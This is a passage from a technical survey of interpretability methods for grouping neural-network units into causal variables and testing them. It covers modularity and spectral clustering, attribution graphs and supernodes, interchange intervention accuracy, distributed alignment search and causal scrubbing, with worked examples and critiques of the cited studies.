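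Finding the best cut exactly takes too long in a large network, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. They put the connection strengths in a matrix A and each unit's total strength on the diagonal of a matrix D, then compute

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

The researcher has to choose the number of groups, k. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each unit a position in k dimensions, where strongly connected units tend to lie close together. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then divides the units into k groups.

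The modularity score Q compares a grouping with chance instead:

Q = Σ [(share of all weight inside g) − (share of all line ends in g)²]

In the four-neuron example, the middle split keeps 10/11 of the weight inside groups. Each half has half of the line ends, so the share expected by chance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and Q is 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41. Putting every unit in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0, so maximizing Q also determines the number of groups. In matrix form, Q = Tr(PᵀÃP) − Tr(PᵀÃ11ᵀÃP), where Ã is A scaled so that its entries add up to 1, P records each unit's group, and 1 is a column of ones.

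Measures based only on weights don't capture what happens when the network runs. They count a neuron's large weights even if its bias is so negative that the neuron never activates. They also don't capture whether two neurons with no direct connection have the same function.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) measured how separate such groups are in trained networks. Its score C is the sum of the squared weights inside groups divided by the sum of all squared weights. Spectral clustering split an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two groups with C = 0.6. Random groups would give 0.5, so the two groups were almost as entangled as random ones. A better division could exist, since spectral clustering doesn't try every grouping.

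Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with an extra reward for a high C, using four groups fixed in advance. This made circuits smaller, and without the reward the circuits for the ten image classes had on average 61% more parameters. The connections between groups made up only 0.37% of the network's parameters, so removing them can't explain the difference. But the groups were no more specialised than groups in ordinary networks, so they were no better as candidates for named variables. In the image networks, groups specialised in certain classes with or without the reward, and in a Gemma model trained on chemistry questions they hardly specialised in either case.

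### Similar responses and similar effects

Two neurons can do similar work without any weight between them, as neurons in the same layer often do. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, therefore replaced the weights in A with measures of similarity. "Upstream" measures compare how neurons respond to inputs. The simplest is the size of their covariance over K inputs:

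S_ij = |Σ (h_i(x) − h̄_i)(h_j(x) − h̄_j)| / (K − 1)

where h_i(x) is neuron i's activation on input x and h̄_i is its average. "Downstream" measures compare how neurons affect the output, for example

S_ij = |Σ Σ (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j)| / K

where the sums run over the inputs and the output scores y_o.

Two neurons can respond similarly even if the network uses neither of them. They can also have similar effects but activate for different reasons. For example, one neuron might promote "Austin" in questions about state capitals and another in articles about music festivals. The downstream formula also takes an absolute value, so two neurons count as similar even if they always push the output in opposite directions.

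Lange and colleagues trained over 300 networks to recognise handwritten digits, using a basic design with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. For each layer, they computed four upstream and four downstream similarity measures and searched for the grouping of neurons with the highest Q under each measure. The groupings from upstream measures were mostly similar to each other, as were those from downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. The same pattern appeared in wider and deeper networks.

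Very different groupings can have almost equal Q scores, so disagreement about groups might mean little. To check, Lange and colleagues scored the groups found with one measure on the similarities from another, and the same divide appeared. They also found that much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that agreement isn't evidence that training organised the neurons by function. Digit recognition may not have natural parts, and they think the two families could agree better on more structured tasks or in larger networks.

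The experiment also showed that a high Q can come from redundancy. Lange and colleagues expected dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. In the basic networks, it raised Q more than the other two methods they tried. Dropout had made neurons within each group behave almost identically. Lange and colleagues add that the chance level in Q was designed for random connections in a graph and may not suit similarities between neurons.

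Units grouped into one variable must respond alike and have similar effects, because a variable in a causal graph has parents that set its value and children that depend on it. If the units respond alike but affect the output differently, no single number describes what the group passes on.

### Information passed between groups

The fourth reason for grouping units is that they exchange information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another:

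I(B; C) = Σ P(b) P(c | b) log₂ [P(c | b) / P(c)]

where the sum covers all pairs of values b and c. Suppose the input A is a fair random bit, and units B and C each copy it. Once B is known, C is certain, whereas without B each value of C has a probability of ½. The mutual information is log₂ (1 / ½) = 1 bit, even though B sends nothing to C.

Subtracting what the input explains doesn't help, because the input determines every activation. For example, if B divides the input by three and C adds B's output to the input, C depends on B, but the corrected measure is still 0.

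An interventional version sets B by hand. Writing do(B = b) for that intervention, it is

I_do(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)]

The researcher first runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. In a second set of runs, the researcher sets B to values drawn with the same frequencies but independently of the input. In the copying example, C still copies A whatever value B has, so P(c | do(B = b)) is ½. The logarithm of ½ / ½ is 0, so the measure is 0.

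This measure was proposed without proof that it is the right one. The support for it was intuition and a simple coin-toss example in which it gives the right answer. The least certain part was which values B should be set to, and how often. It was also unclear how to apply the measure when B and C each cover several layers and information can flow both ways.

Averaging over inputs can also make the measure zero or undefined when one variable affects another. Suppose B copies the random bit A, and C is 1 only when A and B differ. If we set B by hand, C is 1 half the time for either value of B. Flipping B flips C on every input, but the measure is 0 if P(c) also comes from the runs with interventions. If P(c) comes from ordinary runs, the formula divides by zero because C is never 1 in those runs.

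To group units with this measure, a researcher would look for the division of the network across which the least information passes. Trying every division is impossible in a real network, so the researcher would have to use samples or a substitute that takes less computation. They would also need to correct for group size, because a very small group can't send much information.

### Clustering attention heads, then ablating them

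It takes less compute to find candidate groups with statistics and use interventions only to test them. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, did this with three language models. Two have about one billion parameters, and the third has seven billion but uses about one billion for any token.

For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any position. A head counted as "on" if this weight was above the head's own median. Xu then predicted each head's state from the states of all the others, used the fitted coefficients as connection strengths, and applied spectral clustering. The method used some prior knowledge, because Xu chose the number of clusters and the cluster to test partly from existing labels of what the heads attend to.

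Xu ablated the chosen cluster by setting its heads' outputs to zero, and did the same to five random sets with the same number of heads for comparison. The table gives the change in loss, a measure of prediction error, so a positive number means the predictions got worse.

| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss | Average change for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
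| Pythia 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text, inputs where the cluster was found | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, natural text, other inputs | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts the four tests on OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B as passes, one of them weak. The artificial sequences are poor evidence because OLMo predicted only 1% of them correctly before the ablation. On natural text, ablating the OLMo cluster lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, and ablating the Pythia cluster lowered it from 27.9% to 21.1%. These are large effects, but both clusters were in the first few layers, while Xu's general procedure draws the random heads from the whole network. Some of the difference between ablating a cluster and ablating random heads could therefore arise because early heads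 matter more.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. On natural text, its clusters of heads were unrelated to the existing labels. Xu then split the texts into four sets by which sub-networks processed them. One set gave clusters that matched the labels better than those from any of ten random splits. Ablating the best cluster improved the model's loss, though, and improved it more on the other texts. The grouping was statistically real, but these heads weren't helping the model predict the next token.

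Xu recommends judging such tests mainly by the correct token's raw score. This is a doubtful choice, because subtracting 3 from every token's score would lower the raw score without changing any probabilities. Loss and accuracy are easier to interpret. The raw score also makes the OLMoE result less clear than Xu suggests, because the correct token's score fell by 1.52 on the texts where the cluster was found, which counts as damage under Xu's own criteria.

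Ablating a whole cluster shows that its members matter together, but not that they form one variable. If the clustering had merged two unrelated groups of important heads, they would pass the same test.

### Attribution graphs

Most researchers who trace circuits through sparse features still group the features by hand after drawing an attribution graph for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

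The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, an extra network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks from sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = σ(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),  ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the feature activations, ŷ^ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output, and σ is a threshold function, as in a sparse autoencoder. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

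That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections for each prompt. They add an error term for what the reconstruction misses, as with sparse autoencoders, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes linear.

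The attribution graph of this corrected model has four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the active features, with a separate node for each token position
- the error terms
- the most likely output tokens

The arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 to another feature therefore contributes 0.6 to it. The arrows into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

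Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the arrows and rescale them so that those into each node add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of these rescaled arrows, the total influence along all paths is

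B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose a token has an arrow with weight 0.5 to a feature, and the feature has an arrow with weight 0.4 to the output. The token also has a direct arrow to the output with weight 0.1. The token's influence on the output is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. Pruning keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.

Raising the pruning threshold makes the graph larger but more complete. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. In one example, the default threshold of 0.8 gave 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 0.95 gave 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

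The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the options, but it didn't show how the model had picked that option, and no grouping of the nodes can recover that missing step.

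### Merging features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with almost the same role. Ameisen and colleagues merge such nodes into a supernode, which they draw as one box. In one prompt, the model was given the N and had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them into one supernode because only the initial D mattered for this prompt and all three had positive arrows to the same later nodes.

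There is no fixed rule for merging features. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or share the same arrows, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering the features automatically by their output directions or by the arrows between them, but neither method gave all the groups they needed.

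Researchers who group features by what they judge to matter on a prompt can put quite different features together. The "Michael Jordan" supernode in one graph includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Supernodes may also need different members on different prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues say that merging by hand takes a lot of work and "likely loses information".

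To check a supernode, they change all its features at once in the original model and see whether the other supernodes and the output respond as the graph predicts. They usually reverse the sign of each feature's activation, and they keep the attention patterns fixed. In the acronym example, reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the supernode for saying "DA", as expected.

In the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph had two parallel paths to "basketball", one from his name and one from the word "sport". Suppressing the supernode on either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the supernode on the other path. This supports the parallel arrangement, because in a single chain, suppressing the earlier supernode would also have changed the later one.

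The results for 36 + 59 were more mixed. The graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The paths were separate, as the graph predicted, but the graph didn't predict the exact answer.

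These checks are also lenient. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers in which the intervention had the largest effect on the output, and they mostly checked only the direction of the change. In more demanding tests on single features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions became much less accurate many layers after the intervention.

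### Automating the merging

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets anyone compute attribution graphs for models that have trained transcoders, so merging by hand is now the slow step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate it by combining upstream and downstream similarity. For each neuron, they calculate how much every token in the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. They compare two neurons on both lists, set any negative similarity to zero, and combine the two results, u and d, as

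2ud / (u + d)

This harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Spectral clustering then groups the neurons into supernodes, using their combined similarity averaged over many prompts.

Arora and colleagues compared clustering methods on questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 64 clusters. When they ran k-means directly on the two lists, 10.3% of the neuron pairs inside clusters had entirely opposite effects on the output. Using the harmonic mean reduced this to 0.0% and made the clusters much more even in size. But the average silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are well separated, was only 0.19, so many neurons could have gone into a neighbouring cluster almost as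 easily.

Interventions supported some of the clusters. On the Dallas question from the earlier study of neurons, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered that probability to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting one labelled "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas". Most clusters individually had little effect on the answer.

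The automatic labels were less reliable in a second experiment, which used a prompt that led the model to give harmful advice about pills in 28% of its answers. Setting the cluster "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the rate to 88%, as expected from its label. Setting "medication safety deflection" to zero should also have raised the rate, but lowered it to 0%, and doubling that cluster's activations raised it to 38%. The neurons in this second cluster do affect the answer, but not in the way the label implies.

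A language model can also group features, as in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), where GPT-5 mini works from a written description of each feature. It groups the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then revises the groups. It is instructed to separate features for a concept from features that make the model say the word, and to leave weakly related features ungrouped. The paper reports that on 100 questions about capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 cases. The pipeline did well at finding a step that researchers already expected, but this doesn't show that the features in each supernode have the same causal role, since the grouping relies on descriptions that may be wrong.

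Probe prompting tests features on new text before grouping them. According to the forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, the method runs short prompts about the relevant concepts, records how strongly each feature responds, and labels the features using fixed thresholds. Features with matching labels form a supernode. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares these supernodes with matched random groups of features, using two-step factual questions and one model, Gemma 2 2B. It doesn't compare them with groups from another clustering method, so its results don't show whether the labels produce better groups than similarity scores would.

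## Proposing a graph and testing it by intervention

A grouping shows which units belong together, but not what each group computes or which groups depend on which. The high-level model specifies these. Researchers usually write this model by hand, then intervene on the network and check whether it responds as the model predicts.

### Where hand-drawn graphs come from

Many of these graphs start as an algorithm that people already know for the task. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four objects and must compute (a==b)==(c==d), which is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious method is to compare the objects within each pair and then check whether the two results agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a graph of this method, which they describe as widely assumed in cognitive science, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables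 and Distributed Neural Representations*.

Their second task, which drew on linguistic theory, required a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail that they are not playing instruments. The graph has one variable for how the two words are related and one for whether there is a negation. Its output is the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation.

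Researchers also reuse circuits from earlier studies, often starting with the induction head. This is an attention head that detects an earlier copy of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

Nobody has a systematic way to list the candidates. For the equality task, all of these graphs give the right answer on every input:

- one variable for each comparison
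- a variable for the left comparison only, with everything else done in the last step
- a variable that stores the first object, with all the comparing done in the last step
- a variable that counts the matching pairs, with the answer True when the count is 0 or 2

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the first three. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a clear limitation of its methods is that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is there. If every candidate gets a low score, an untested graph might still fit. When a network does something surprising, researchers may have no candidate to test.

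### When a graph counts as an abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define when a small model correctly describes a large one. They call this relation constructive abstraction, and it has three parts.

First, there is a grouping in which no unit belongs to more than one variable. Second, each variable X has an alignment map π_X. The map can be undefined for some activations, but every value of X must be reachable. Third, the two models must agree under intervention:

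τ(L with intervention i) = H with intervention ω(i)

L is the network and H is the high-level model. The function τ applies all the maps to a complete run of the network, and ω uses the same maps to translate the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give every high-level variable the same value as translating the intervention first and then running the high-level model. The intervention has to set the whole group that maps to a high-level variable, because part of a group has no high-level value.

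Any alignment of this kind is a combination of three operations. Marginalisation removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values. Value merge treats different values of a variable as the same.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the operations with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

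Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),  Y₃ = x₁ + x₂,  Z = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)/2

On the input (7, 4), the hidden values are 3, 0 and 11, and Z is 7. The simplification goes as follows:

1. Marginalise Y₃. The output now reads the inputs directly, with Z = (Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. Merge Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable Y\*, whose value on this input is the pair (3, 0).
3. Merge the values of Y\* into two, 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and 0 otherwise. The output is then x₁ when Y\* is 1 and x₂ when it is 0.

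The final model is easy to read. It determines which number is larger, then outputs that number. Geiger and colleagues present each step as a constructive abstraction of the previous model, but the last step doesn't satisfy their definition. Suppose the input is (2, 9) and a researcher copies Y\* from the run on (7, 4). The model before the last step outputs (3 + 0 + 2 + 9)/2 = 7. In the final model, Y\* is 1 and the output is 2. The network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, which the final model discards and an exact version would have to keep. The final model still gives the right output on every ordinary input, so only an intervention reveals the mistake.

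Merging some of a variable's values is usually desirable, though. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" describes the cause better than one with a value for every shade.

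They also built a small equality network by hand to show the whole procedure. Four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for the left comparison and the other four for the right. Marginalisation removes the later hidden neurons, variable merge forms the two groups, and value merge turns their activations into True or False.

The researcher can derive the maps for these hidden groups from the network's runs. If the left comparison is True on an input, the map assigns True to the left group's activations on that input. If the same activations also occur on an input where the comparison is False, no map exists and the abstraction fails. The map is undefined for activations that never occur, so researchers test with values copied from real runs.

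### Testing the equality graph

In the base input (1, 1, 2, 3), the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is False. In the source input (4, 5, 6, 6), the left pair doesn't match. If a researcher replaces the base's left comparison in the high-level model with the source's, both comparisons are False. Because they agree, the model predicts True.

The researcher then performs the matching interchange intervention on the network, copying the left group's activations from the source run into the base run. If the grouping and the graph are right, the network's answer changes from False to True.

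Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two outputs match:

IIA = (interventions with matching outputs) / (interventions performed)

The following table shows the same test with four sources. It compares the prediction with the results for three groups of units that a researcher might have chosen: one that holds the left comparison, one that the network ignores, and one that holds the final answer.

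| Source | Prediction | Left comparison | Ignored units | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6, 6) | True | True | False | False |
| (7, 7, 8, 9) | False | False | False | False |
| (2, 3, 4, 5) | True | True | False | True |
| (6, 6, 1, 1) | False | False | False | True |
| IIA | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An IIA of 0.50 is therefore no evidence for the graph when half the predicted answers are True. Units that have no effect on the output reach that score, and so do units that have a large effect but encode a different variable.

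If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. A test set with many uninformative pairs can therefore give a misleadingly high score. IIA is also an average, so a few serious failures may barely lower it. Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter measure, the largest disagreement over all interventions.

The hand-built network handles three kinds of object, which gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Each comparison can be tested on 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. Replacing both comparisons at once, each from its own source, gives another 81³ = 531,441 tests. The network's output matched the graph's in every test.

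Tests that replace two variables at once are necessary. A forum post by Erik Jenner and co-authors describes a network that makes several copies of one calculation and outputs the majority result. Changing one copy never changes the output, so a graph in which the copies have quite different roles can still pass every test that changes one variable at a time. It fails when the researcher changes several together.

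### Finding the units by gradient descent

So far each variable has had its own neurons. When a network stores variables as overlapping directions, no grouping of whole neurons may work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The graph has one variable for each input. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the researcher takes the first variable from the source, (1, 1). Both variables are then 1, so the graph predicts True. But copying h₁ from the source gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False.

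The graph is fine, but the units are wrong. The network has rotated the two inputs by 20°, so the researcher needs to rotate them back:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂,  y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Now y₁ equals the first input and y₂ equals the second. If the researcher copies y₁ from the source and undoes the rotation, the hidden activations are 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network outputs True.

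In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by gradient descent:

1. The researcher chooses a graph, a place in the network such as one hidden layer, and the number of dimensions k that each variable gets. The search doesn't change any of these.
2. The search starts with a random rotation matrix R.
3. The program runs the network on a base input and a source input and rotates both activation vectors. It replaces the first k entries of the base vector with those of the source, then rotates back:

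   h′ = Rᵀ [first k entries of R h_source, remaining entries of R h_base]

4. The network finishes its calculation from h′. The high-level model performs the matching intervention and supplies the correct answer.
5. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to that answer. If p is 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and if p is 0.1 it is 2.30.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to lower the average loss. The network's weights and the graph stay fixed.
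7. The researcher measures IIA on new pairs of inputs that the search has not seen.

A graph with two variables uses two sources and two separate blocks of entries. Testing on held-out examples matters because gradient descent chose R to make the interventions succeed on the training examples. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues made 640,000 examples for training R and 19,200 for testing. However, according to the caption of their results table, the scores are accuracy on training data, and each is the best of three runs, so they may be somewhat too high.

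DAS takes far less time than trying every grouping. In a layer of 32 neurons, there are about 600 million ways to choose 16. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds.

### Comparing several candidate graphs

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the equality task until it made no errors, then ran DAS with three graphs. The table gives the best IIA across layer widths and subspace sizes. The last column gives the best score they found in the first layer when each variable had to consist of whole neurons.

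| Variables in the graph | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Left comparison only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first object is the wrong variable. The scores for the other two graphs fell to chance by the third layer, as they would if that layer held only the final answer. With whole neurons, the best graph scored only 0.73, so a researcher who tested only neurons might have rejected that graph.

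Both high-scoring graphs can be correct, because marginalising the right comparison turns the first graph into the second, which gives less detail. The size of the subspace also affected the score. In a layer of 16 neurons, the score for both comparisons rose from 0.88 with an intervention size of one to 1.00 with a size of eight.

The language task separated the graphs much less clearly. The model was BERT, an older 12-layer language model, and the search covered only the marker token at the start of the text. At layer 9, a graph with variables for negation and the word relation scored 1.00, as did a graph with only the word relation. A graph that just stored one of the words still reached 0.96. No whole-neuron version of a learned alignment scored above 0.51. The paper also gives scores for a brute-force search over neurons, but all nine are identical to those for the equality task, which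 suggests a copying error.

To find out what the "word relation" subspace held, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace. Replacing the identity of a single word there gave an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace had stored the two words, and a later step could work out the relation from them. The same check on the equality network gave 0.51, so its left-comparison subspace didn't contain the first object. A variable can therefore score perfectly even when there is a more detailed graph with different variables, and looking for one with this second search takes little compute.

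They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance. The search couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search. Non-linear maps give the search even more freedom.

Later in 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues took the same approach to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gave a price and a range, and Alpaca had to say whether the price lay within the range. They compared four graphs:

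- a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit
- two variables, one for each limit
- a variable for the distance between the price and the middle of the range
- a variable that stores the range itself

The two graphs that check limits matched Alpaca's behaviour under intervention much better than the other two. As in the equality task, these two graphs are compatible, because the first is the second with one variable marginalised. The study showed that DAS could work on a general-purpose language model, and its version learned the subspace's size instead of fixing it. But Alpaca is now a small, old model, and all four graphs came from the researchers' ideas about how to solve a very simple problem.

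Researchers have since used DAS on various other models. Some later work combines several graphs when no single graph fits every input, but someone still has to propose the graphs first.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a graph differently, by simultaneously replacing all the activations that the graph implies are interchangeable. If the graph is right, the network's performance should stay the same.

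The researcher specifies the network's computational graph and a smaller graph that interprets it. They also specify which node in the network's graph each node in the smaller graph stands for. They don't need to give an alignment map from activations to values. For example, they can say that a group of units holds the result of the left comparison without saying which activations mean True.

There are two kinds of replacement. If a node matters according to the graph, the researcher may replace its activation with one from any input on which the corresponding variable has the same value. If a node doesn't matter, the replacement can come from any input at all. On the equality task, the procedure runs backwards from the output:

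1. Pick a reference input, such as (1, 1, 2, 3). The correct answer is False.
2. The output depends on the two comparisons. For the left one, pick a random input whose left pair also matches, such as (7, 7, 5, 9). For the right one, pick a random input whose right pair also differs, such as (4, 6, 8, 3).
3. According to the graph, the left group uses only the first two objects. Keep 7 and 7, and take the other two from a random input. The left group might then run on (7, 7, 0, 4).
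4. Do the same for the right group, which might run on (6, 1, 8, 3).
5. Give every unit that the graph leaves out its activation on another random input.
6. Compute the output and its loss, then repeat with many reference inputs and take the average.

The only facts kept from the reference input are that its left pair matched and its right pair didn't. If the network uses only those two facts, it should still output False. If the left group also depends on the third object, replacing that object may change the output.

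Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with ones from random inputs rather than set them to zero or an average, because the usual claim is that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a network trained with dropout that normally uses module M2 but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero triggers the backup, so M2 looks useless. Giving M2 its activation from another input does not trigger the backup, so performance drops.

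### Unfolding the graph into a tree

Step 3 needs some care when one node feeds several others. Suppose A is the input and D is the output, with arrows from A to B and C, from B to C and D, and from C to D. Three routes lead from A to D: A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D.

If a researcher replaces the activations of B and C in the ordinary way, D depends on at most two inputs, one through each of its parents. But the hypothesis might be that B affects D directly and that B's effect through C doesn't matter. To test this, the researcher has to give B one value when it feeds D and a different value when it feeds C.

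Causal scrubbing therefore unfolds the graph into a tree, in which every route from input to output has its own copies of the nodes. B appears twice and A appears three times. The researcher can use a different input for each route. The program doesn't have to build the tree, because it calls the same function again for each parent of each node.

The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so large graphs take a lot of computation. In one of Redwood Research's experiments, a single run combined up to 51 inputs.

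That experiment used a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The score was the share of the network's performance that survived the replacements:

100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network)

L_network is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the labels are shuffled. If these are 2, 2.5 and 4, the score is 75%.

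The broadest claim was that three attention heads matter. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third checks that no closing bracket comes before its matching opening bracket. Two further claims described how these heads get their information, one for the first two heads and one for the third. Adding the first of these claims gave a score of 88%, adding the second gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%.

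A more detailed graph permits more replacements, so its score is usually lower. A 72% score for a detailed graph may therefore be better evidence of understanding than an 88% score for a vague one.

Redwood Research also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model and found that it recovered only 35% of the performance. They then revised the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens, allow extra routes for information, and treat three earlier heads separately, which raised the score to 86%. Without the low first score, they would have had little reason to look for the missing routes.

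Causal scrubbing hasn't been used much since. In a later comment on the post, one of its authors wrote that the negative results led the team to give up interpretability research within months. The author also suspects that others avoid the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on small models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

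### How the two approaches differ

Constructive abstraction is a definition, while IIA and causal scrubbing are tests that researchers can run. Erik Jenner and co-authors compare them in detail.

| | Constructive abstraction | IIA | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the network | Any setting of whole groups that the maps can translate | Values from other inputs | Values from other inputs, chosen separately for each route |
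| Changes to the high-level model | The matching ones | The matching ones | None |
| What is compared | Every variable | The two models' outputs, case by case | The network's average score before and after |
| Alignment map | Needed for every variable | Needed only for inputs and outputs | Not needed |

In the equality example, an interchange intervention changes the left comparison from True to False and checks that the answer changes too. Causal scrubbing only uses replacements that keep the left comparison the same, so it shows that the network treats all inputs with the same comparisons alike, but doesn't directly test what happens when a comparison changes.

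For this reason, Geiger and colleagues argue that causal scrubbing does not show that interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the graph. They describe it as a test of a much simpler graph whose three variables are the input, the output, and a switch that turns the replacements on or off.

An extreme case supports their criticism. Suppose the high-level model has a node for every node of the network, and each one stores everything it receives. Two different inputs then never produce matching values, so no replacement is allowed and the score is perfect. Erik Jenner and co-authors note that the other methods they compare reject this graph.

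Causal scrubbing is also more lenient because it compares average losses, so it can miss changes that comparing the loss on each input would reveal. If the loss rises from 1 to 3 on one input and falls from 3 to 1 on another, the average stays at 2 and the score doesn't change, although the network's behaviour has changed on both inputs.

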